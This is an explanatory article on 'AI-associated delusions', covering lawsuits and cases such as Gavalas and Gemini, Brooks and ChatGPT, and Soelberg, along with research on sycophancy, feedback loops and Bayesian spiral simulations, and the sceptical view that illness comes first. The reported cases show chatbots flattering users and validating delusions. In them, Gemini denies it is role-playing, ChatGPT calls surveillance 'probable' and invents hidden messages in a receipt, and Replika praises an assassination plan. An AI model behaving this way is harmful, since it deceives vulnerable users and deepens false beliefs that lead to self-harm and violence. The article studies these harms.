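# Risky patterns of chatbot use: grandiose and persecutory conversations, romantic attachment and heavy dependence

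## The conversations in question and the terms used to describe them

Since 2025, journalists, clinicians and lawyers have described people who developed delusions, withdrew from family and friends or came to serious harm during weeks of intensive conversation with an AI chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. The popular label is "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. Several psychiatrists dislike it because the reports mostly concern delusions and seldom the other features of psychosis. A more careful term is "AI-associated delusions", meaning delusions that appear, grow or change in connection with chatbot use, whether or not the chatbot caused them. The conversations in these accounts turn to similar themes: cosmic or religious missions, plots against the user, romance with the chatbot, and reliance on it as the user's main contact or as a source of hidden truth. Researchers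 disagree about whether such conversations damage people, are mostly a sign that the person was already ill, or do no harm to the great majority who have them.

A lawsuit that Joel Gavalas filed against Google in a California federal court in March 2026 involves most of these themes. *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026) reports that his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, began using Gemini in August 2025 for shopping, writing and travel planning. He named the chatbot Xia, and its messages began to address him as its husband, according to transcripts that the Wall Street Journal reviewed for an article that also appeared in To Vima as *Gemini said they could only be together if he killed himself*. Joel alleges that Gemini's messages later warned Jonathan of federal agents outside his house and described Joel as a foreign asset. The complaint, quoted in Wallman's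 *Read the lawsuit alleging Google A.I. chatbot coached Florida man to suicide*, also alleges that Gemini convinced Jonathan he had been "chosen" to lead a war to free it from captivity. On 29 September, armed with knives, he drove to a site near Miami's airport to intercept a truck that never came. He died by suicide on 2 October.

Google disputes this account. A spokesperson described the exchanges as fantasy role play, and Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* maintains that Gemini identified itself as AI and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. In the transcripts, Gemini reminded him on several occasions that it was a language model engaged in fiction, but the story then resumed. The complaint alleges that when he asked in August whether they were role-playing, Gemini said no. Gavalas already had serious problems before these conversations. His wife wanted a divorce,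 he faced a domestic violence charge to which he pleaded not guilty, and nobody was paying the mortgage, according to the Miami Herald's *Lawsuit*. His father knew of no mental illness. Even a complete transcript could not show what Gavalas would have come to believe that autumn without Gemini.

### Delusion, psychosis and mania

A delusion is a fixed false belief that a person holds despite contrary evidence and that their culture or religion does not ordinarily share. This definition follows the DSM, the American psychiatric manual. Its fifth edition, as quoted in *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions*, requires that the person hold the belief firmly despite "incontrovertible and obvious proof or evidence to the contrary". *Understanding delusions* notes that a patient may hold a delusion with the same conviction as any other personally important belief, so introspection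 is a poor way to recognize one.

Psychiatrists sort delusions by theme. *I was trying to save the world*, a study of delusion-like ideas among Western practitioners of Buddhist meditation, lists the types most common across cultures. People with persecutory delusions believe that other people, groups or governments are planning to harm them. People with grandiose delusions believe they have special powers, talents or standing. People with delusions of reference believe that ordinary events and objects carry messages meant for them. People with erotomanic delusions, a rarer type, are convinced that someone, often a stranger or a public figure, is in love with them.

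The erotomanic type doesn't fit chatbot cases well. A patient who believes that a newsreader loves her is wrong about what the newsreader has expressed, whereas Gemini did produce declarations of love. If Gavalas had a delusion, it was about what was producing those words. *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that, according to the lawsuit, he believed Gemini was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near the airport.

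Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that may include delusions, hallucinations (perceiving what is not there) and disorganised thought. Mania is a period of abnormally high or irritable mood and increased energy. During mania, people sleep little, think and talk fast, and often overestimate their abilities. Severe episodes can include grandiose delusions.

These terms are harder to apply to a real user than to define. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, spent 300 hours over 21 days in May 2025 talking with ChatGPT and came to believe that he had found a mathematical formula that could take down the internet. The New York Times showed hundreds of pages of the chat to the Stanford psychiatrist Nina Vasan for an investigation that also appeared as DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. She saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic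 features". The therapist Brooks began seeing in July, after the conversations had ended, did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Brooks had asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and he gave up the belief soon after a different chatbot rated its chances of being true at close to zero. The belief, though harmful while it lasted, therefore does not fit the term "fixed" well.

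### Unusual religious belief

Without the clause about culture and religion, whole congregations would count as ill to anyone who did not share their faith, because the only tests would be whether a belief is false and firmly held. Psychiatry therefore keeps a separate term, the overvalued idea, which *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs* defines as a rigidly held, preoccupying belief that others in the person's culture or subculture share. The same paper cites the psychopathologist Andrew Sims on how to tell religious experience from illness. He advised looking for other signs of psychosis, such as hallucinations or disordered thought, and at whether the experience enriches the person's life afterwards or the person declines as people with a mental disorder do.

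Some cases are still hard to classify. *Religious psychopathology*, a review of how often delusions and hallucinations have religious content, found that such content is relatively common but that there is no agreed boundary for what counts as religious, a problem that grows as people take up traditional ideas outside any church. *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (Bond, 2026) tells the story of Micky Small, a Californian screenwriter who believed in past lives long before she used a chatbot. Many people share that belief, and it is not a symptom. But Small also expected a soulmate from 87 of those lives to meet her on a particular beach at sunset on 27 April 2025, because ChatGPT had given her the date and place. This expectation was of a different kind because it was specific, no community shared it, and it proved false that evening.

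### The recurring patterns

Five patterns recur in the accounts, often several in one person.

- Long sessions on grandiose or religious themes. Grandiose content is talk in which the user has a special identity, mission, power or world-changing discovery, such as Brooks's formula. In a religious example, a lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT stoked the delusions of an Alabama woman who took her own life in 2025, as Harrison Dupré (2026), in *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic*, reports.
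- Persecutory questioning, in which the user asks whether someone is watching, targeting or plotting against them. After writing to security agencies about his discovery, Brooks wondered whether he had drawn unwelcome attention, and ChatGPT replied that surveillance by at least one of them was "now probable".
- The chatbot as partner or main contact. A teacher told Rolling Stone that her partner of seven years had come to regard ChatGPT as a trusted companion within four or five weeks: "He would listen to the bot over me", in the passage that FlowingData's *When AI chatbots affect real relationships* (2025) reproduces.
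- Outputs taken as revelation. Small went to the beach and, four weeks later, to a Los Angeles bookstore, because ChatGPT had named the hour. This is authority projection: treating the chatbot as a superior guide and, at the extreme, as a sovereign or divine authority.
- Inability to do without it. Chad Nicholls of Ohio spent six months building a therapy chatbot that ChatGPT had encouraged, at his computer until two in the morning and again from six, while he withdrew from his family, according to CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*.

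The last pattern combines two conditions that researchers measure separately. Emotional dependence means needing the chatbot for emotional stability and feeling distress when it is unavailable. Problematic use means use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of their life. Nicholls's account fits problematic use better. A person can use a chatbot frequently without having either condition, as a programmer might who works with one all day.

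These examples show what the patterns look like, but they are a poor guide to how often the patterns end badly. Small, Nicholls and Brooks all belong to the Human Line Project, a support network whose founder, Etienne Brisson, has heard from more than 400 people with similar stories. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes the network's members as people who went through unhealthy attachments or breaks with reality. Someone who discussed past lives with ChatGPT for a month and then lost interest has no reason to join the network or contact a reporter.

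### How a chatbot produces and remembers text

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that companies train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given the words "the capital of France is", the model assigns a high probability to "Paris". It picks a likely continuation, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the reply is complete. Unless the developers add a search tool or some other check, no step in this process tests whether the text is true. The same process can therefore produce a fluent passage about a new branch of mathematics whether or not that mathematics exists.

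A model trained only to predict text converses erratically, so developers train it further. People rate the model's replies, and the training makes replies like the highly rated ones more likely. Raters favour accurate replies when they can recognise them, but they also favour replies that agree with them. The result is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user at the expense of accuracy. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who read part of Brooks's transcript, told the Times that users tend to like hearing that they are great, and that it is easy to go too far in telling them so. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the update had made it too flattering. OpenAI said the problem also included "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". It reported that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to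 under 6% with GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o.

The earlier conversation also shapes each reply. Every time the user sends a message, the software gives the model as much of the earlier exchange as fits, and the model continues it. If the last hundred pages read like a thriller about a lone genius and a surveillance agency, the model will most likely continue the thriller. Toner compares chatbots to improvisational actors adding to a scene. Brooks wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million, so most of the text the model was continuing was its own. A delusional spiral is a long exchange of this kind, in which a false belief grows more elaborate as the user and chatbot build on each other's messages.

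Brooks stopped believing his theory after he described it to Gemini from scratch and Gemini dismissed it. The Times reporters then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the middle of his ChatGPT conversation, fewer than 20 messages each time, and asked for the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, confirming his supposed breakthroughs. The test covered only one conversation and two models from 2025, so it cannot show how often this happens, but it suggests that the same scenario can get a sober answer when it is presented in a first message and an indulgent one when it follows a series of credulous messages.

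Memory extends this effect beyond a single conversation. In early 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's past chats, so a new conversation may start with the old story already in place. Google made Gemini's memory automatic and persistent in August 2025, the month Gavalas began using it. Small dates her own spiral, and those of many people she has met since, to ChatGPT's memory change. She may be right, but the overly flattering GPT-4o update also came out in April 2025, so timing alone cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

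### Harm, association and cause

"Associated with harm" can refer to very different outcomes. The harm may be the delusion itself, a hospital admission, self-harm, suicide or violence. In one case involving violence, the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old from Connecticut, allege that ChatGPT intensified the paranoid delusions of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, before he killed her in 2025. The harm may also be isolation or low mood, which are far more common and far easier to study. Evidence about one of these outcomes does not carry over to the others. For example, a survey that links companion chatbots with loneliness does not establish whether they are linked with psychosis.

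Two things are associated when they occur together more often than they would by chance. Suppose people who watch television late at night sleep worse than people who do not. The television may be keeping them awake. Or they may be watching because they cannot sleep. This is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. Or a newborn baby may be both disrupting the parents' sleep and leading them to watch television at night. The baby is then a confounder, a third factor that produces both.

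All three possibilities arise with chatbot use. A person entering a manic episode is awake at night, talkative and full of large ideas, and may therefore spend ten hours a day with a chatbot. Cannabis may be a confounder in Brooks's case. He used it regularly and used more during the conversation, which Vasan thought significant because the drug can cause psychosis. Brooks disagreed, saying he had used it for decades without psychological trouble. Sleep loss is harder to classify. It may come first and cause both the long nights online and the illness, or the chatbot may keep the user awake and the lost sleep may cause the illness, in which case it is part of the harm the chatbot causes.

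In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, or about 560,000 of 800 million, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people in a population that large will be psychotic or manic in any week, with or without a chatbot, and the estimate does not distinguish them from people whom ChatGPT made ill.

### From a warning to a field of study

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might set off delusions in people prone to psychosis, when there were hardly any cases to examine. Cases began to emerge in the spring and summer of 2025. Brisson founded the Human Line Project in April after a relative's delusions, Rolling Stone published its report on spiritual fantasies in May, and the Times and the technology site Futurism published more reports in June. Lawsuits followed, at first mainly against OpenAI and then,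 with the Gavalas complaint, against Google. OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model Small had used, in February 2026, so some of the best-known stories concern a product that ChatGPT no longer offers. Systematic research began about a year after the press coverage. In April 2026 Stanford researchers published an analysis of the chat logs of 19 users whose conversations had spiralled. Other studies that year examined psychiatric patients and ordinary users, most of whom had never come to the attention of a reporter or lawyer.

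## The view that user and chatbot strengthen a false belief together

Some psychiatrists and cognitive scientists think chatbots help produce delusions. In their account, the user's idea and the chatbot's agreement reinforce each other until the user is certain of something a sceptical friend might have talked them out of.

In his 2023 editorial, Østergaard argued that a chatbot's messages are so lifelike that users easily feel a person is writing to them, although they know nobody is. He suggested that this conflict between feeling and knowledge may fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis, according to Briefly's *The Emerging Problem of "AI Psychosis"*. He also worried that the technology is too complex for most users to understand, which leaves room for paranoid explanations (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026, *Characterizing the spiral*). The idea began as a gut feeling after he tried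 ChatGPT. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he says he is now "quite certain that there is a causal relationship", but calls his own opinion "quite uninteresting" until someone tests the hypothesis.

### How the loop works

Both of Østergaard's reasons concern how users interpret the chatbot. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) places more emphasis on the chatbot's replies. Folie à deux is the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. Two of the paper's authors treat patients in UK mental health clinics, where they have seen something similar in people with emerging psychosis and mania.

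Suppose a woman's colleagues go to lunch without her. She asks a chatbot whether they are excluding her, and adds that she may be overthinking it. Sycophancy makes the chatbot likely to validate the suspicion. Its reply is fluent and confident and seems to come from a knowledgeable outsider, so she treats it as a second opinion. Confirmation bias also leads her, like most people, to give more weight to support for what she already suspects than to objections. In her next message, she leaves out the doubt and mentions another slight. The model continues from text that now includes this message, so its next reply starts from a stronger suspicion than its first.

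Meanwhile, she comes to believe that the chatbot understands her. She talks to it more and to her colleagues less, so the colleague who could have explained that the lunch was arranged at the last minute never gets the chance. In the theory, isolation keeps the loop going by removing the people who would have interrupted it.

Dohnány and colleagues expect some people to be more susceptible than others. People with psychosis often reach firm conclusions on little evidence. People with social anxiety may prefer a partner who cannot reject them, and so lose the ordinary contact that would have tested their fears. They also note that chatbots give in too readily when a user challenges them. If so, a user who argued against the suspicion could probably have persuaded the chatbot too, and the direction of the loop depends heavily on what the user is already inclined to believe.

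To test whether such a loop can occur, the team had two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, talk to each other. One copy played an employee with some degree of paranoia and opened with the complaint about lunch. The other played a chatbot with one of six personas, which ranged from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A third copy scored each message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Across 300 ten-turn conversations, a more paranoid chatbot message predicted a more paranoid user message next (a coefficient of 0.374), and a more paranoid user message predicted a more paranoid chatbot reply (0.450). Both effects remained after the team controlled for the pairing of personas, the stage of the conversation and each speaker's own previous level of paranoia.

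The second coefficient is more useful because it measures something a real chatbot might do to a real user. The first measures how a language model behaves when playing a person, and a language model follows the tone of a conversation for the same reason a chatbot does. We can't infer from it whether a human employee would have become more suspicious or closed the window. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge this limit, call many aspects of their proposal speculative, and say they do not know how common the loop is.

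The companionship part of the theory has less support than the rest. Dohnány and colleagues cite one relevant experiment, in which people answered general-knowledge questions with a chatbot's advice. How far they shifted towards the advice depended more on how intelligent they thought the chatbot was than on whether they thought it was conscious. Answering trivia questions is very different from forming a delusion, but the result suggests that thinking a chatbot is intelligent may be enough for a user to be misled by it, even without loving it.

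### Agreement and elaboration

Augustin and colleagues accept that a user and a chatbot can strengthen a false belief together, but they treat the term "folie à deux" as a metaphor. In classical folie à deux, a dominant partner passes on a delusion that has already formed, whereas a chatbot has no delusion to pass on. They think the comparison does capture a belief that drifts because nobody in the conversation challenges it.

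They also argue that a chatbot contributes two things besides sycophancy. The first is mirroring of the user's wording. In an analysis they cite of 1,319 GPT-4o conversations, the model adapted to the user's style mostly at the first message, while users moved towards the model's style gradually. Nobody has shown that closer mirroring makes delusions more likely. The second contribution is new material tailored to the user's history, which they call "hyperpersonalized generation".

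The case of Stein-Erik Soelberg shows why the third might matter. According to press reports that Augustin and colleagues quote, he asked ChatGPT to scan a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. ChatGPT responded sycophantically, complimenting his eye and agreeing that the receipt needed a full analysis. It then produced the analysis, with supposed references to his mother, whom he later killed, and to his former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and an ancient demonic sigil. Agreement alone would have left Soelberg with a suspicion about the receipt, but ChatGPT also gave him specific findings that appeared to support it.

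### Why grandiose ideas are easy to agree with

Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, led a 2026 review in *The Lancet Psychiatry* of 20 such cases from media reports. The abstract of an earlier version with about 15 cases, *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026), describes three recurring themes: a spiritual or messianic revelation, a belief that the AI is sentient or godlike, and a romantic attachment to it. Many of the conversations began with practical tasks and escalated into fixation.

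Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that early help with work or study persuades users that the chatbot is competent, and that they then extend this trust to personal or philosophical questions, where it has not been shown to be reliable. Allan Brooks, for example, first turned to ChatGPT for help with his son's school assignment. After it had explained the homework correctly, it must have seemed a reasonable judge of a new formula.

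Morrin's team, quoted in Managed Healthcare Executive (2025), described a "slippery slope" in which validation can amplify the themes that matter most to the user and draw them into more conversation. The cycle repeats until the user is "epistemically unmoored from 'consensus reality'". In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, Morrin called the result "a sort of echo chamber for one".

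Grandiose ideas plausibly do especially well with chatbots because telling someone that their theory is brilliant combines agreement, praise and encouragement, and human raters tend to reward all three. Agreeing with a persecutory idea, such as that the neighbours are watching, frightens the user, so a chatbot trained to please might just as well offer reassurance. A grandiose idea also gives the user and chatbot something to do. The chatbot can draft a plan for a mission or a paper about a discovery within a minute, whereas a friend would probably ask for evidence first. This explanation is inferred from how developers train chatbots, and does not rest on a measured difference. Agreement also fed suspicion in the cases of Soelberg's receipt and the simulated lunch, which both involved persecution.

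The review is much more cautious about cause than its title suggests. Its abstract concludes that the evidence so far suggests chatbots reinforce delusions, not that they create schizophrenia in people who were well. The cases come from news reports, which can easily miss an earlier episode or a family history, and few of the people had a structured psychiatric assessment. Augustin and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the review, state that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. They distinguish chatbots that amplify an existing illness from chatbots that act as a catalyst for new beliefs in healthy people. They compare the second group to conspiracy belief and cults, not to schizophrenia.

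### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

It is tempting to think that only a gullible or ill person could take a flatterer seriously for three weeks. The mathematics of belief gives some reason to doubt this. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, works as follows:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the idea is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

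In a toy example with invented numbers, a man gives his new theory of physics a one in ten chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. He assumes the chatbot is an honest expert that would praise a true theory two times in three and a false theory one time in three. Each favourable reply therefore doubles his odds. After five, the odds are 32 to 9, and he is 78% sure the theory is true.

But a chatbot that praises every theory would have praised this one whether or not it was true. The ratio is then 1, so the five replies give him no evidence and his confidence should still be 10%. Suppose instead that the chatbot flatters half the time and judges honestly the other half. It would praise a true theory five times in six and a false one four times in six, so each reply should multiply his odds by only 1.25.

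| Favourable replies | He thinks the chatbot is honest (×2) | He knows it flatters half the time (×1.25) | He knows it always agrees (×1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 12% | 10% |
| 2 | 31% | 15% | 10% |
| 3 | 47% | 18% | 10% |
| 4 | 64% | 21% | 10% |
| 5 | 78% | 25% | 10% |

The man's arithmetic is correct in every column, but in the first he misjudges his source. He also counts five replies from one conversation as five separate opinions, although each reply continues the text of the one before. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with the dials of belief*, build their account on this misjudgment of the source. They treat a chatbot's output as testimony and argue that memory, a steady persona and a warm manner can all make it seem more reliable. Such features would raise the multiplier the user applies in the table without making the chatbot more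 accurate.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, turned this kind of reasoning into a simulation. The simulated user wants to know which of two things is true, for instance whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulation they are safe, but she starts undecided, giving each possibility a 50% chance. Each round of conversation has four steps.

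1. She voices an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she voices that view 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two findings. Each favours safety with probability 3/5 if vaccines are safe and 2/5 if they are dangerous.
3. The bot reports one finding. An impartial reply picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, even if the bot has to invent it. A setting called π fixes the chance that any given reply is sycophantic.
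4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the bot is impartial.

The full update rule for the last step is:

new belief in H ∝ P(reply | findings) × P(findings | H) × old belief in H

H is one of the two possibilities, and the first probability on the right reflects what the user believes about how the bot chooses its replies. If she trusts the bot, each finding it reports shifts her odds toward danger or safety by a factor of 1.5, since 3/5 divided by 2/5 is 1.5. Starting from even odds, she needs twelve more reports of danger than of safety to become 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous. Chandra and colleagues call the spiral "catastrophic" if she reaches that level within 100 rounds.

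With an impartial bot, the reports favour safety three times in five, and the simulated user's calculated chance of a spiral is below one in a hundred. A sycophantic bot makes a spiral more likely because her own opinions affect the evidence she sees. If she voices a worry early on, the bot confirms it, which makes her more likely to voice it again and receive more confirmation. Other simulated users happen to begin on the side of safety and become certain of the truth for equally poor reasons. The bot does not aim to persuade anyone of either view.

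The team ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. Spirals were significantly more frequent than with the impartial bot even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, and their frequency rose with the share of sycophantic replies. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users spiralled. No information from the world reached them, so the opinion they voiced first tended to determine the outcome. As a rough guide to real chatbots, Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that leading models responded sycophantically 50% to 70% of the time.

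They then tested whether falsehood alone could explain the result. A second bot invented findings just as often, but at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also misled some users, but at every setting it misled fewer than the sycophantic bot did. The difference is the effect of the feedback between what the user writes and what the bot reports.

### Whether true statements or warnings would help

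In the simulation, stopping the chatbot from making things up reduces the number of spirals but doesn't end them, because the bot can still choose which true findings to report. Even when vaccines are safe, each finding has a 2/5 chance of pointing towards danger, so at least one of the two findings does so in 64% of rounds. A fully sycophantic but truthful bot will then report that finding to a user who voices a worry. In the vaccine example, the bot mentions the child who had a severe allergic reaction and leaves out the new study that found no link with autism, although both reports are accurate.

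Chandra and colleagues also tested warning people as a remedy. The simulated user knew the bot's strategy fully, except for how often it flattered, so she had to estimate its sycophancy and the truth about vaccines together as the conversation went on. Spirals became much rarer at every level of sycophancy. Very sycophantic bots lost most of their influence, because a user who hears nothing but agreement soon works out why, discounts the replies and stays close to her original 50%. But when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, warned users still spiralled significantly more often than users of an impartial bot. These bots were honest often enough to be worth listening to, and users could not tell which replies were honest.

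With both remedies in place, users spiralled less than unwarned users did with the same truthful bot. Oddly, though, a flattering bot that told only the truth misled warned users more often than one that could also lie. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selected truths are harder to detect statistically than inventions, so users become suspicious more slowly. They compare this to a known result in economics, in which a prosecutor who chooses what to investigate can raise the conviction rate even when the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing.

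The cases fit this to some degree. Brooks came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering him and carried on regardless. So did Eugene Torres, an accountant. He came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and he took more ketamine and cut off his family on the chatbot's advice. Although the model is simple, it seems right to conclude from it that developers should reduce sycophancy itself and not rely on fact-checking and warning labels.

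### From a possible spiral to an actual one

The simulation proves that a spiral does not require a stupid or irrational user. It proves much less about Brooks or Torres, mainly because the simulated user starts out undecided, at 50%. Most people would put the chance that they live in a false universe, or have found a formula like Brooks's, far below one in a thousand. In the model, a user at one in a thousand would voice the idea in about one of every thousand messages, and the sycophantic bot would confirm the sensible view in response to the other 999. Chandra and colleagues report that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers the rate of spirals but leaves the pattern between conditions the same. So the model explains how someone who is unsure may settle on the wrong answer, but not how a wild idea comes to seem possible in the first place. Real users may get there through play,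 since people often try out ideas they do not believe, and a chatbot will readily develop them.

The simulated user also has no one else to ask, such as a sister or a doctor, so the simulation starts with the isolation that Dohnány and colleagues are trying to explain. Brooks's belief began to collapse when he consulted one other source, a different chatbot.

Some people may resist this kind of spiral better than the ideal reasoner that Chandra and colleagues present as an upper limit on resistance. The user in their model takes every reply into account for 100 rounds, whereas real people skim, get bored and distrust machines on principle. Someone who never updated their beliefs on anything a chatbot wrote would be reasoning poorly by Bayesian standards, but they would be safe from the spiral.

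A person can also be 99% sure of something false without having a delusion. The simulated user would give up her belief if the evidence went against it, and twelve reports of safety in a row would lower her confidence from the 99% threshold to about 50%. The model therefore fits a case like Brooks's better than that of a patient who stays convinced despite every objection.

None of this work shows how often spirals happen. The figure of one half at full sycophancy depends on parameters that Chandra and colleagues chose as plausible but did not measure in any population. They are right that even a tiny increase in risk would affect many people when a product has a billion users, but the size of the increase is unknown. Augustin and colleagues say that their spiral is a model of a process and does not explain why only a minority of users come to harm. Stanford's analysis of 19 users' chat logs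 can show whether chatbots wrote replies of this kind, but it covers only users already known to have spiralled.

There is better evidence that chatbots can change beliefs at all. In *Playing with the dials of belief*, Morrin and colleagues cite live debates in which GPT-4, given basic facts about its opponent, was more persuasive than a human about 64% of the time. They also cite randomised trials in which conversations with a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the effect lasted. In those trials the chatbots argued against the false belief and their persuasiveness did some good, which is hard to reconcile with the view that long conversations with a chatbot are harmful in themselves.

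It is also unclear whether heavy chatbot use comes before or after a false belief takes hold. Morrin and colleagues note that heavier use often seems to precede stronger conviction, as the loop predicts. But they do not rule out reverse causation, since a person whose world is already becoming strange and frightening might turn to a chatbot for reassurance. Olisaeloka and colleagues find it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads to intensive use, which then makes the condition worse. In most cases, Morrin and colleagues would say the chatbot triggers, prolongs or is part of the context for a change of belief, but is not its sole cause.

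They suggest that clinicians record what happens when a patient stops using the chatbot for a while. If the conversation is sustaining the belief, a break should weaken it, and this may happen in some patients. In others, the delusion persists without the chatbot, which they think is more consistent with an underlying vulnerability to psychosis.

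## The view that the illness comes first and the chatbot supplies its theme

If a delusion persists after a patient stops using a chatbot, the chatbot may have done little to cause it. Sceptics suspect this is usually the case. They think people become psychotic or manic for familiar reasons, such as inherited risk, drugs or lack of sleep, and the illness takes its theme from whatever technology is around. Someone who now believes that ChatGPT has chosen him for a mission might have believed the same of his television in 1975.

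### Technology in delusions since 1810

In 1810 the London apothecary John Haslam described James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a machine called an "air loom" was controlling him with magnetically charged gases. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk named such devices "influencing machines". His patients blamed these machines for their thoughts, movements and bodily sensations. The machines resembled the most advanced technology of the day, but something about them was always inexplicable.

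*Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviews later studies that used hospital records to track how such themes changed. Among 120 Slovenian patients from 1881 to 2000, delusions of influence and control became significantly more common after radio and television arrived. American records from 1913 to 1999 show a similar rise in delusions about radio, television, telephones and radar. Delusions about the internet followed in the late 1990s, and several doctors found them even in patients who had never used it. The largest recent study covered 228 adults with psychosis at one American clinic between 2016 and 2024. Of the 201 who had delusions, 104 described delusions involving technology, such as hacked devices or coded messages online. The odds of such delusions rose by about 15% a year, enough to triple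 over eight years, but the confidence interval runs from 1% to 31%, so the true rise could be very small.

Psychiatrists call this pathoplasticity. The details of a delusion come from the surrounding culture, while its general type, such as persecution or control, stays much the same. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, apply the idea to chatbots, borrowing the phrase "old wine in new bottles" from an older paper. They point out that a person who is convinced the neighbours are spying may have schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease, which may need different treatments. Diagnosing people by the presence of AI in their delusions makes the same mistake as diagnosing all three conditions as "neighbour psychosis".

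The historical studies cannot show whether radio or the internet also made anyone ill, because the researchers looked at people who were already ill and counted what their delusions were about. Bokhari and colleagues concede that the argument can become circular, because any new theme seems to confirm it. A fairer test would be to predict which themes will appear with which technology, but nobody has done that.

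*An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) reports that older cases of technology delusions mostly involve persecution, whereas the chatbot cases so far are more often grandiose. Chatbots' tendency to praise their users might explain the difference, as might reporters' preference for stories about people who thought they had saved the world.

### The wave of patients that never came

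Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, conclude that "AI psychosis" is most likely not a distinct disorder and describe it as familiar psychopathology in a contemporary form. Nielsen and Osler argue that if chatbots could make healthy users psychotic, clinics should be seeing far more cases, given how many people now use chatbots.

John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, thinks chatbots very rarely set off psychosis in people who were well. When he began reading about "AI psychosis" in the news, he expected a wave of patients, but none arrived. "What we're seeing in emergency departments and outpatient clinics seems very different," he said in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?*.

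This is good evidence against an epidemic but weak evidence against a smaller effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 people in a city develop psychosis for the first time each year and chatbots add 15 more. No single psychiatrist would notice the difference, but in a country with 60 such cities, the increase would amount to 900 extra patients a year.

Clinicians may also miss cases because they do not ask about chatbot use. Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues (2026) report in *The Parallel Consultation* that it is not yet a standard question at intake and that patients rarely bring it up. They cite a survey of Americans aged 12 to 21 in which 63% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. Not all clinicians share Torous's impression, either. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), clinicians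 at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched their records because they had noticed more patients with AI-related delusions, though such cases turned out to be rare overall.

### Four roles for the chatbot

Torous complains that any case involving AI now gets the same label. In 2026 he proposed a typology in *The Lancet Digital Health* with the computer scientist Matthew Flathers and Spencer Roux, a member of a patient advisory board at Harvard. It classifies cases by what the chatbot did. The summary on the website of Torous's Division of Digital Psychiatry gives four real examples.

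- As a catalyst, the chatbot sets off new psychotic symptoms in someone who was previously healthy. The example is Allan Brooks, whose 300 hours of conversation grew out of a question about pi.
- As an amplifier, it makes existing symptoms worse. An Australian woman was in the early stages of psychosis when a chatbot validated her distorted beliefs, and her symptoms worsened.
- As a co-author, it helps to develop a harmful story. Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Nielsen and Osler recount that his "girlfriend" on the companion app Replika had called his plan "very wise" and said she was "impressed" that he was an assassin.
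- As an object, it is what the delusion is about. A Florida man lost access to a ChatGPT persona, and his grief ended in a fatal encounter with police.

A chatbot can play several of these roles in one case. Whether it was a catalyst or an amplifier depends on the user's earlier health, whether it was a co-author depends on what it wrote, and whether it was an object depends on what the user believes. If the complaint in the Gavalas case is accurate, Gemini was a catalyst, a co-author and an object.

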